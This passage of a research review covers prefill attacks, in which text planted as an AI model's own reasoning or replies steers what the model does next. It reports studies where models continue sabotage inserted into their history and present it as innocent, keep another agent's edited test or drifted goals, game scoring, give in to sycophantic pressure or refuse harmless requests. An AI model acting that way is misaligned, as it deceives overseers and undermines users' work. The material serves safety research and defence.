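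To measure resistance, GPT-5 judged whether the model's final answer departed from the position in the inserted text. To measure detection, the researchers explained that some of the model's earlier text might have been planted and asked whether it was all genuine. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" at once, without reasoning. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of genuine text the model claims + share of inserted text it disowns)

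A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, however often the text is inserted.

### Detecting and resisting

Opus 4.5 never disowned text it had written. When the inserted text argued against its preference, it disowned about 35% of the reasoning (a balanced accuracy of 67.6%), a similar share of the openings, and only 9% of the earlier replies. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, disowned almost nothing.

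These rates depend heavily on how the model is asked. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it caught 95% of the inserted reasoning. A question that didn't mention tampering produced lower scores than the standard question in every condition. The 35% is therefore a low estimate of what Opus 4.5 can detect when asked, and it is weak evidence of what the model notices when nobody asks.

Opus 4.5 abandoned the planted position 48.6% of the time when the inserted reasoning opposed its preference. As the table shows, it often did only one of the two things.

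| Inserted text | Disowned it but followed it | Resisted it but claimed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the reply | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

The position of the inserted text probably explains part of this pattern. A model that has to finish someone else's sentence is already partway through the argument, but when the inserted text is a complete earlier reply, the model gets a new user message and can answer differently. In about half the cases where Opus 4.5 resisted an earlier reply, it gave its usual answer without commenting on the change.

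Across all models, placements and directions of argument, the correlation between balanced accuracy and resistance was only 0.08, so the models and conditions with better detection didn't have more resistance. This correlation compares average rates, and the two could still be related within a conversation. For inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's figures imply that it both detected and resisted the text in about 24% of cases, compared with the 17% or so expected if the two were independent.

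When the system prompt warned Opus 4.5 that some of its text might be planted, detection rose by 24 to 28 points and resistance by 17 to 45. But the warning also made the model more likely to wrongly move away from a genuine earlier reply, which happened in 12% of cases, up from 1%.

### Style and preference

Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted arguments in a different style while keeping the same position. This let them compare the effect of an unfamiliar style with the effect of an opinion contrary to the tested model's usual one.

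For Opus 4.5, a foreign style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, enough to raise a detection rate of 20% to about 54%. Arguing against the model's preference multiplied the odds of detection by only 1.7, but it multiplied the odds of resistance by 32 for Opus 4.5 and by at least 6.5 for every model. Style had small effects on resistance, and their direction varied by model.

The other two Claude models resembled Opus 4.5, but Gemini 3 Flash's detection depended on the opinion in the text, and a foreign style made no difference. Some models that seemed unable to detect foreign text could do so when its style was extreme enough. Gemma 3 27B disowned 1% of text in capital letters and 96% of text in a cute internet dialect. DeepSeek V3 disowned only 7.5% of text even in that dialect.

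Since Claude relies on style to detect inserted text, a better imitation should escape detection. The researchers showed each model five of its own ordinary replies before asking it to write the text for insertion. Opus 4.5's detection rates in the three placements then fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less.

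Another test used 331 questions about ethics and traits such as seeking power. Opus 4.5 resisted inserted reasoning 86.8% of the time on these questions, compared with 48.7% on the harmless ones, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. When it objected, it blamed a loaded question or called the inserted text its own mistake, and almost never identified the text as planted.

### Disowning failures

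Longer and more realistic transcripts give a model more clues, many of them unrelated to authorship. Wang and colleagues collected software repair tasks, other agent tasks and ordinary chats from six models, then asked models which transcripts were theirs. Opus 4.5 did best on the software tasks and was near chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 did well on chats and badly on the software tasks.

GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim a software repair as their own if it had worked, which suggests they used success as a clue. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it remembered the whole thinking process. Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly all of the software transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. A model with this bias catches nearly every forgery, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

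When the testing software reloaded saved transcripts from GPT-5.2, it sometimes added a tag containing a long code to the end of a reply. People viewing the transcript couldn't see the tag, but the model could, and Opus 4.5 cited it as evidence that the text wasn't its own. Removing the tags lowered the attribution rate on chats from 34% to 10%.

A model's explanation of its verdict doesn't reliably identify these clues. In the experiment with harmless preferences, Opus 4.5 cited odd structure, mainly the visible thinking tags, in 97% of the inserted reasoning it caught. But the genuine replies that Wang and colleagues print for comparison contain the same tags, and the model never flagged genuine text as inserted when asked the standard question. So the tags probably don't fully explain how it caught the insertions, and its stated reason may be a rationalization.

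To give every model the same material, the researchers also took 198 conversations from public collections and replaced one assistant turn in each. Fourteen models rated how likely the turn was to have come from a different source than the others. Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn higher than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 Mini did so only 34% of the time, so it tended to find the replacements less suspicious than the originals. This test measures whether a model notices a mismatch, not whether it recognizes its own writing, because the original replies weren't its own and some of the replacements were.

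When the models only had to continue these conversations, fewer than 1% of their replies mentioned tampering. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier account by some of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), described the ability to detect it as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

### A limit on any judge

Better training might remove many of these errors, but it can't remove all of them. If a judge sees only the text, its accuracy depends on how different the inserted text is from what the model would have written. The usual measure of that difference is the total variation distance:

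D = ½ × sum over all texts x of |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is the probability that the model would write x at this point, and Q(x) is the probability that the other source would insert it. D is 0 if the two sources are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

Suppose the judge answers "mine" for some set of texts A and "not mine" for the rest. It is right about a share P(A) of the genuine texts and 1 − Q(A) of the inserted ones, so:

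balanced accuracy = ½ × [P(A) + 1 − Q(A)] = ½ + ½ × [P(A) − Q(A)]

The best choice of A contains every text that the model is more likely to write than the other source is. For that set, P(A) − Q(A) equals D, so no judge can do better than:

highest possible balanced accuracy = (1 + D) ÷ 2

For example, suppose only two replies are possible. The model writes the first 80% of the time, and a forger chooses it 30% of the time, so D is 0.5. A judge that labels the first reply genuine and the second inserted is right about 80% of genuine replies and 70% of inserted ones, an average of 75%, which is the maximum.

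Opus 4.5's 67.6% implies that D was at least 0.352 for the inserted reasoning. The true value was probably much higher, because the model reached a balanced accuracy of 96% on the same kind of text when it could reason first, which requires a D of at least 0.92. The model therefore left most of the available evidence unused when it was asked the standard question. If a developer samples a reply from the model and pastes it into an identical conversation, D is 0, and no judge can do better than guessing, whatever the question.

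An attacker usually wants a particular kind of reply, which makes the inserted text less typical of the model. But a judge that relies on this will label the model's own mistakes as inserted. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, and an attacker samples it until it gives one, then inserts that reply. D is 0.99, so a judge could score 99.5% by labeling every harmful reply as inserted. It would mislabel each harmful reply that the model really gave in the conversation, because nothing in the text distinguishes it from an inserted one. If 100 of 100,000 conversations contain such an insertion, about 999 of the others contain a harmful reply that the model really gave, so roughly 91% of the replies labeled as inserted would be the model's own.

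The model should stop and correct the reply whether someone forged it or the model made a real mistake. Detecting who wrote the text is not enough to make a model robust, because the most dangerous forgery looks exactly like a real mistake, and a real mistake does the same damage.

Introspection can bring a model closer to the limit on how well it can tell who wrote the text in its turn, but not past it. Its activations are the same for identical tokens, whoever wrote them, so they don't record authorship. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' self-knowledge, describes their self-recognition as "amnesic" because it relies on statistical regularities instead of memory. Exceeding the limit requires information from outside the text, such as the encryption that shows Claude produced a block of reasoning.

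### "Did you mean to say that?"

Models seem to use their activations when they judge what they meant to say. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey then forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually answered that the word was an accident.

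A model could reach this verdict by rereading the sentence and judging "bread" an unlikely reply. It could also check its activations from when it first processed the sentence, since these already contain information about what it was going to say. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey kept the text the same and added a pattern of activations associated with bread while the model processed the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the forced word as intentional much more often, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

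Two controls support the second possibility. One added an unrelated concept, to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The other added the bread pattern after the forced word, which didn't make the model accept the word. The model's judgment therefore depends partly on what it was representing before the word appeared. That representation may not be an intention, though. The added pattern might only make bread seem relevant to the sentence, so the reply looks less strange.

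The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It peaked in a different layer from the one that worked best in Lindsey's other introspection tests, which suggests that models have several introspective mechanisms. In a related test on large open models, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that a model often detected that its activations had been disturbed but couldn't identify the added concept, and tended to guess common words such as "apple". A model might sometimes disown a word in a similar way, because it detects that something is wrong without identifying what.

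G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found what look like two separate forms of self-recognition. One appears in how certain a model is about the next token, measured by entropy:

H = −sum over all tokens v of p(v) · log p(v)

Entropy (H) measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and about 0.06 when one has a probability of 99%. Five models each read replies to the same 20 prompts, and each had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's. The difference was roughly zero in models with about 2 billion weights and between 0.1 and 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. A base model showed almost no difference. This recognition is implicit, since the models weren't answering a question about who wrote the text.

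The other form of detection appears when someone asks the model whether its text was planted. The researchers told Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, prefilled a reply about haggis, and asked the model whether the start of its answer was planted. In the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of a yes ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced the model's stored activations for the user's message with those from a message that asked about haggis. The probability of a yes fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

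The reverse swap made the model disown answers it had chosen freely. Both swaps changed the verdict even when the researchers made them after the reply was complete, so the model seems to compare the reply with its earlier plan only when it has to give a verdict. Neither swap worked through the activations that track how surprising each token is and partly control the entropy effect. A model could therefore react to foreign text without being able to report it.

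Being able to report that someone else wrote part of a reply doesn't make a model safe either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), ten open-weight models claimed to have intended 25.3% of the replies that an attacker's prefill had produced. Training made their answers about intention more accurate, but not their answers to a question about outside tampering. The training also made most of the models more likely to comply with harmful requests after a prefill.

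### Sabotage that was already under way

Researchers also deliberately insert misconduct into a model's history to see what it does next. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* described two tests of four Claude models working as research agents inside an imaginary AI company. In one test, the models started the task themselves, and none sabotaged it. In the other, the history already contained reasoning and actions, written by a different model, that showed an intent to sabotage the research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

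The models' reasoning sometimes differed from what they told the user. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, Mythos Preview presented its work as innocent 65% of the time. The rate was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the institute doesn't know why.

Prefill awareness makes the continuation rates harder to interpret. Suppose a model continues 10% of the sabotage attempts it believes are its own and none that it recognizes as planted. If it recognizes 30% of the planted attempts, the measured rate is 7%. If it recognizes 90%, the measured rate is 1%, even though the model would be just as likely to continue an attempt it had really begun. A low rate may therefore reflect good values, good detection or both.

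Wang and colleagues gave models 500 invented transcripts of serious misconduct, and Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. The researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had really behaved that way, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown its own misconduct. It may have disowned the invented transcripts because they showed misconduct, rather than because it recognized that someone else had written them. Detection and resistance are also only loosely connected, so a model that recognizes an insertion may still follow the inserted plan.

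When asked, all four models could also reliably tell the institute's test scenarios from real use. The tests still give fairly direct evidence about one real situation, in which an agent takes over from another model partway through a task. The other model did write the earlier turns in that case, so an agent that notices this is right, but it still has to decide what to do about them.

### Inheriting another agent's goals

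Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether one model can catch it from another. Their agents managed a simulated fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from outsiders urged them to cut emissions. They measured drift by where the money went:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) ÷ total budget

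If the agent invests its whole budget, drift is the share in the wrong stocks. For example, an agent that should buy profitable stocks but puts a quarter of its money in green ones and the rest in profitable ones has a drift of 0.25.

GPT-4o-mini drifted under this pressure. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps when they ran the fund from the start. Menon and colleagues then had them take over for ten steps from a run where GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. Versions that reasoned first did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder test, where the instructions called for a change of goal after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did.

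The new agent inherits a portfolio as well as a text, so imitation of the earlier turns may not be the only cause of the drift. In the harder version, most models identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently when the system prompt stated that the budget included existing holdings, and struggled when the prompt didn't. Giving a model the same portfolio with no history would show how much of the drift comes from the text.

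Menon and colleagues suspected that a model's own history might influence it more than another model's would. They had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned first. This shows that a genuine history can outweigh new instructions in some models, but not that authorship matters, since no model received the same history from another source.

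Inherited drift was also much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first but was pressured to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The task involves little more than sorting a list, so the right action may have been easier to see. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier.

Newer models still have trouble with work that another model began. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) gave frontier models sessions in which a weaker model had already done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test. To pass, a model had to check the work, repair it and report the problem honestly. The models passed 81% of these sessions, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In many of the failures, the model pointed out the cheating but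 left it in place. In one session, the weaker model had edited the test. OpenAI's Astra kept the edited version, while Anthropic's Opus restored the original.

Discarding the inherited work is sometimes the better choice. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studied coding tasks that passed from a weaker model to a stronger one. When the stronger model continued from the full record, it recovered less than half of its usual quality advantage. With Claude models, starting over was cheaper and more accurate. But when a task passed from a stronger model to a weaker one, deleting the record and keeping only the edited files made the results worse.

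## Can a model be trained to overrule bad reasoning that looks like its own?

When a model answers after a chain of thought, by default it mostly follows the reasoning already there. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having models continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning. A 32-billion-weight model from DeepSeek normally gave safe answers to 72.2% of a set of harmful requests, but only 35.1% when it had to continue from the reasoning of a small, poorly aligned model.

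The small model also followed good reasoning. When it continued from the large model's reasoning, its safety score rose from 14.0% to 51.1%, and its accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 77.8% to 91.2%. Training models to ignore their reasoning would therefore lose these gains. Peng and colleagues looked for a way to teach a model to overrule bad reasoning while still using good reasoning.

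### How RECAP works

RECAP is a reinforcement learning method. Its training set contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 math problems. For about half of the harmful and harmless requests, the researchers prefilled the model's chain of thought with 500 words of reasoning in favor of answering the harmful requests or refusing the harmless ones.

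For each harmful request, the researchers sampled five chains of thought from a weakly aligned model and used a safety classifier to pick an unsafe one as the prefill. For the harmless requests, they fine-tuned the same model until it was far too cautious, then used its arguments for refusing as prefills. One example pairs a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, with a prefill describing the question as unsafe.

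The model then makes 16 attempts at each prompt, each time continuing the reasoning and writing an answer. Other models score only the final answer, for safety if the request was harmful and for helpfulness if it was not. An attempt that follows the prefill to its conclusion scores badly, so the model has to abandon the prefill to get a high reward.

Training compares the attempts at each prompt with one another:

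advantage = (reward − average reward for this prompt) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the tokens in the first and last attempts more likely and those in the middle two less likely. If all four attempts had earned the same reward, there would be nothing to learn from comparing them, so the method discards prompts on which every attempt fails or every attempt does well.

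In simplified form, training maximizes this quantity:

objective = average, over the tokens after the prefill, of min(r · A, clip(r) · A)

A is the advantage of the attempt containing the token. The ratio r is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and clip(r) is r limited to the range 0.8 to 1.28. If a token in a successful attempt had a probability of 10%, raising it to 12.8% improves the objective, but raising it further does not improve it more. This keeps any single update from changing the model too much.

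The average leaves out the prefill, which the model didn't write, so training doesn't teach the model to produce or avoid those words. The prefill is still part of the context, so training can change how the model responds to it.

### What the training achieved

Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the same prompts without prefills. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The first three rows show the percentage of safe answers, the fourth the percentage of helpful answers to harmless requests, and the last two the percentage of math problems solved.

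| Test | Original model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| Harmful requests with prefilled reasoning | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Jailbreaks, no prefill | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Harmless requests | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Math, general set | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| Math, competition set | 70.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model responded safely to nearly all plain harmful requests, but about a fifth of its answers were still unsafe when its reasoning started badly. RECAP almost eliminated those failures. It also avoided the overrefusal (turning down harmless requests) that ordinary training caused here. RECAP's small gains in math are close to the variation between training runs, so the safest conclusion is that it didn't hurt math performance. Human annotators who checked 250 answers rated 92.8%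 of RECAP's as safe, compared with 82.0% after ordinary training, so the safety improvement doesn't depend on a single automated judge.

The researchers also tried attacks designed to get around the new behavior. In one, they replaced the entire chain of thought with bad reasoning and closed it, so the model had to answer immediately. The RECAP-trained model gave safe answers 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the ordinarily trained model. In another, they told the model partway through to start again and gave it the same bad prefill, up to three times. RECAP's score fell only to 97.4%. It did less well against unfamiliar jailbreaks in the request itself, such as harmful tasks disguised as code. Between 12% and 21% of these still succeeded, compared with 29% to 48% after ordinary training.

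RECAP seems to have taught the model more than to spot where a prefill ends and change direction there, which could be enough to do well on prefilled tests. Only 31.1% of the model's first reconsiderations came in the first quarter of the reasoning it wrote after the prefill, and 12.0% came in the last quarter. On jailbreaks with no prefill, where the model wrote all the reasoning itself, it reconsidered in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training.

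### Why the prefill has to be bad

A separate set of training runs varied the share of harmful requests that were prefilled. These runs left out the math problems and prefilled only the harmful requests, so their scores don't match those in the table. With no prefills, 69.2% of answers to jailbreaks were safe. Prefilling a quarter of the harmful requests made no real difference (67.2%), but prefilling half raised the score to 79.3%, and prefilling three quarters raised it to 85.8%. Prefilling all of them lowered it to 80.4%.

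According to Peng and colleagues, the drop occurs because the model never learns to start reasoning safely by itself if every harmful request in training comes with reasoning already under way. Even so, prefilling every request worked better than prefilling none, at least against jailbreaks. The drop in helpfulness was clearer, from 96.0% with a quarter of the requests prefilled to 89.8% with all of them prefilled.

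Training with *good* reasoning as the prefill worked much worse than training without prefills. Only 33.9% of answers to jailbreaks were safe, compared with 63.4% without prefills and 89.5% with bad ones. On plain harmful requests, 71.9% of answers were safe, compared with 97.4% without prefills. A model that starts from good reasoning can earn its reward by continuing it, so it gets no practice at producing that reasoning or at recognizing when reasoning is wrong. The two scores for training without prefills, 69.2% and 63.4%, suggest that differences of a few points in these runs mean little, but the gap between good prefills and none is far too large to dismiss.

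This fits Qi and colleagues' account of shallow safety training. To counter prefilled replies, they gave the model examples of recovery, whereas RECAP provides only the flawed start and the model has to find the recovery itself.

### Writing out the correction

In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a stronger model to edit 1,000 chains of thought so that each includes both a mistake and its correction. In 800 of them, the reasoning starts to refuse a harmful request, drifts into considering how to help, recognizes the danger and returns to refusing. In the other 200, it starts to help with a harmless request, becomes needlessly worried and then corrects itself. The researchers then fine-tuned models to reproduce the whole chain, much as Tsui fine-tuned Llama on traces containing errors and corrections.

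Unlike RECAP, this method trains the model to predict the flawed reasoning as well as the correction. The model could learn to produce more dangerous reasoning, and would then be safe only if it corrected that reasoning every time. The overall results don't suggest that this did much harm. On a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 26.0% to 9.0%.

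Zhu and colleagues tested resistance to forged reasoning by taking 150 safe chains of thought, having a strong model insert a turn toward compliance, and asking each tested model to continue. Training with AdvChain lowered the attack success rate on the DeepSeek model from 74.7% to 9.3%, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of flawless refusals lowered it only to 54.7%. A rival method with 15 times as much data lowered it to 14.7%, but the resulting model refused 66.4% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 18.0% for the AdvChain model and 16.8% for the original.

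AdvChain's advantage was much smaller on Qwen3-4B. The original model followed the forged reasoning 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.7% after training on flawless refusals and 8.7% after AdvChain training. Ordinary safety examples were therefore enough for about four fifths of the improvement. The forged chains also closely resemble AdvChain's training data. The researchers made both by having a strong model insert a wrong turn into good reasoning, but an attacker has no reason to keep to that pattern.

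The two methods suit different developers. AdvChain needs a capable model to write the examples, but the fine-tuning runs on eight consumer graphics cards. RECAP used 32 data-center chips for the 8-billion-weight model and 64 for a 14-billion-weight model, because it has to generate and score many attempts at every prompt. But developers using RECAP don't have to decide in advance what a good correction looks like.

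### Answering as if the pressure weren't there

Both methods train a model to argue its way out of trouble. Consistency training aims for a model that the manipulation doesn't affect in the first place. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a study from Google DeepMind, begin with pairs of prompts. One is a clean question, such as what 2 + 2 is, and the other is the same question with something added, such as a remark that the user likes the answer 5. The model answers the clean question, and training then makes that answer more likely after the manipulative version:

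loss = −log P(answer to the clean prompt | manipulative prompt)

Nobody has to write the right answer, but the model must already give it when asked plainly. So the researchers kept only the harmful requests that the model refused in the clean version and granted in the manipulative one.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, the training reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but also made the model noticeably less willing to answer harmless requests that look suspicious. A second version of the method compares activations instead of words, and trains the model to process the end of the manipulative prompt as it would the end of the clean one. Across two sets of jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time with the second version and 5.7% with the first. The model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests with the second version and 75.5% with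 the first. The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally.

The idea should extend easily to own-voice text, because a developer can make a clean version of a conversation with a forged reply just by deleting the reply and asking the question again. But resistance learned from other kinds of pressure may not carry over. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained two open models to ignore an argument for a wrong answer that the user had read somewhere. They then tested the models on other kinds of pressure, including a wrong answer planted in the assistant's previous turn. In that test, the user asked the model to reason through the question again without relying on the planted answer.

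Standard consistency training against someone else's argument made OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b significantly more likely to go along with a planted answer that appeared to be its own. Imran and colleagues don't establish why. The model may have learned to stick to what it would have said without interference, and treated the planted answer as what it would have said.

They also found that the standard method discourages a model from mentioning manipulation, because it trains the model to reproduce its answer to a clean question, which contains no manipulation to mention. After training, both models still gave in on some questions, but when they did, they were less likely to mention the argument that had swayed them. This would have made the failures harder to spot for anyone monitoring the chain of thought.

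Their alternative, rate matching, rewards the model only for how often it gives the suggested answer. Suppose it does so in 40% of attempts under pressure and 5% without. The reward for each attempt under pressure is:

reward = −(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40)

T is 1 if the attempt gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. An attempt that gives it scores −0.21 and one that doesn't scores +0.14, so training pushes the rate of giving the suggested answer from 40% down toward 5%. The model can write anything in its reasoning, including that the user's argument is tempting. On forms of pressure outside the training data, both models gave in less often on average and largely kept mentioning the pressure, although gpt-oss-20b mentioned the kind it was trained on less often. The method needed 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for standard consistency training, but it sampled 256 answers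 to each.

These results come from very hard questions, and the models got no more than about a quarter of them right. The researchers also compared only one answer given under pressure with one given without it, so some of the switches must be due to chance. This matters less for the differences between training methods, because chance affects all of them.

Consistency training can also strengthen a fault a model already has. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave open models one of four faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including both versions that Irpan and colleagues tested. The training usually reduced reward hacking, where a model games its scoring system instead of doing the task. But it reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Africa and Mani suggest that pressure to be consistent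 removes brittle behavior and reinforces stable behavior, so it can make a model that reliably agrees with users do so even more reliably.

### From small models to real use

All of RECAP's results come from models with 4 to 14 billion weights, and AdvChain's from models with 7 billion or fewer. The models that Peng and colleagues used for their main results were also not very safe before the training. A leading model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests has less room to improve, and its remaining failures may be different. The Gemini result shows that training against manipulation can work on a large commercial model, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind today's best models, and the test didn't involve reasoning.

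Whether the gains extend to a model's own errors probably depends on the type of error. When a request is plainly harmful, a model can tell from the request alone that it should refuse, without working out where the bad reasoning went wrong. RECAP's model did almost as well when its whole chain of thought had been replaced as when it had room to reconsider, which suggests that it was judging the request more than the reasoning. That is a good way to handle harmful requests, and the improvement on jailbreaks without prefills shows that it helps when the bad reasoning is the model's own.

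This training wouldn't help with a problem like the five shuffled cards, where the question gives no hint of the answer. Peng and colleagues left math prefills for future work, partly because it is harder to say which flawed solutions would teach a model something useful. Tsui's correction traces are more encouraging because they helped with planted errors in math even though they were mostly about other subjects. But being more willing to reconsider won't fix a mistake that a model makes because it doesn't know the answer.

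Long conversations are harder still. RECAP's repeated attack had three rounds, all within one reply, and Zhu and colleagues say that AdvChain covers only corrections within a single turn. When a user talks a model out of its position over twenty messages, the model makes a series of concessions, each a little further from where it began, so there is no single mistake to go back to. In Imran and colleagues' experiment, standard consistency training backfired only on the planted-answer test, which was also the only test that spanned more than one turn.

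### What resistance can cost

Every prefill in RECAP's training contained bad reasoning, so on those prompts the model could have earned a full reward by doing the opposite of whatever the reasoning recommended. The prompts without prefills discourage this rule because the model has to act on reasoning it wrote itself, and its math scores show that it still can. A more direct check would be to prefill the trained model with sound reasoning from a stronger model and see whether it still benefits. Such prefills raised the small DeepSeek model's math score by 13 points.

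Distrust of a model's own replies has done measurable harm elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues warned Claude Opus 4.5 about planted text, it abandoned some genuine replies, and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse when Li and colleagues removed its earlier replies. A model that second-guessed its earlier replies could change its plan halfway through writing a program or contradict advice that the user had already acted on.

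Even a very small side effect on ordinary answers could matter, because attacks are much rarer than ordinary use. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, RECAP prevented about 20 more unsafe answers for every 100 harmful requests with prefilled reasoning. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack of this kind, RECAP would prevent about one more unsafe answer in every 5,000 conversations. A side effect that spoiled one ordinary answer in 5,000 would be just as common, but too rare to measure on a benchmark with a few hundred questions. Preventing one unsafe answer may well be worth spoiling many ordinary ones, but a developer can't judge that without measuring both effects.

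The best evidence on this trade-off concerns persuasion. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions and followed many possible continuations of each debate. The researchers scored each turn by whether its answer was right and how many right answers came after it, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring turns. One version learned only from cases where a model should have held firm, another only from cases where it should have given way, and a third from an equal mix of both.

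In half of the test conversations, the model's side began with a right answer and the other speaker disputed it. In the other half, the model's side began with a wrong answer and the other speaker offered the right one. The table shows how often two Llama models ended up with the right answer in each case.

| Training | 8B, started right | 8B, started wrong | 70B, started right | 70B, started wrong |
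|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training the smaller model only to resist doubled its ability to keep a right answer but cut its ability to accept a correction by two thirds. In the larger model, the same kind of training eliminated the ability to accept corrections without improving the ability to keep right answers, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. Balanced training did better than resistance training on every measure, including those of resistance.

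A test that looked only at resistance could have missed the drop in accuracy that came with resistance training. Before training, asking the 70B model whether it was sure lowered its accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%. After resistance training, the same question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but the model was only 43.9% accurate before being asked. With balanced training, accuracy was 73.2% before the question and 73.4% after it.

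Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict, with about 96% accuracy, whether the smaller model would change its answer, using only the probabilities it gave to that answer and to the alternative. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference, so an attacker would gain nothing by sounding sure. Relying on these probabilities is sensible for trivia, but it also means that the model will reject a true correction it finds implausible and accept a falsehood it finds likely. An attacker would therefore do best to choose a falsehood the model finds plausible.

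The models tested were from 2024, and the questions had short, checkable answers. The researchers also warn that resistance to persuasion could make a model stubborn and therefore harder to control. An agent might resist a user who tells it to stop, because the user is, in a sense, trying to change its mind.

### Being firm about the conclusion

Balanced training makes sense when holding out wrongly and giving way wrongly are about equally bad. For some requests they aren't. Let p be the probability that an argument for complying is sound, L the harm done by complying if it isn't, and B the benefit lost by refusing if it is. Complying is worthwhile only if:

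p > L ÷ (L + B)

For a trivia answer, wrongly switching and wrongly refusing to switch do about equal harm, so the model should switch when the argument is more likely right than wrong. If complying wrongly would do 1,000 times as much harm as refusing wrongly, the model should comply only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the argument is sound. Almost no argument in a conversation can justify that much confidence, especially one that may have been written to deceive. For the worst cases, it is simpler and safer for the model to decide in advance to refuse, however good the argument looks.

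Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave and why, relies mostly on explaining its reasons but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Such a rule forbids the same act whether the argument for it comes from a user, a web page or the model's own chain of thought, so the model doesn't need to detect forged reasoning. RECAP's training does something similar by rewarding the same final answer whatever reasoning came first.

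A model should be firm about only a small number of conclusions. If it were equally firm about who won a football match, no argument could correct its mistakes, and if it treated every request near a dangerous topic as settled, it would go back to refusing harmless requests. The firmness also has to hold in situations that training didn't cover, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

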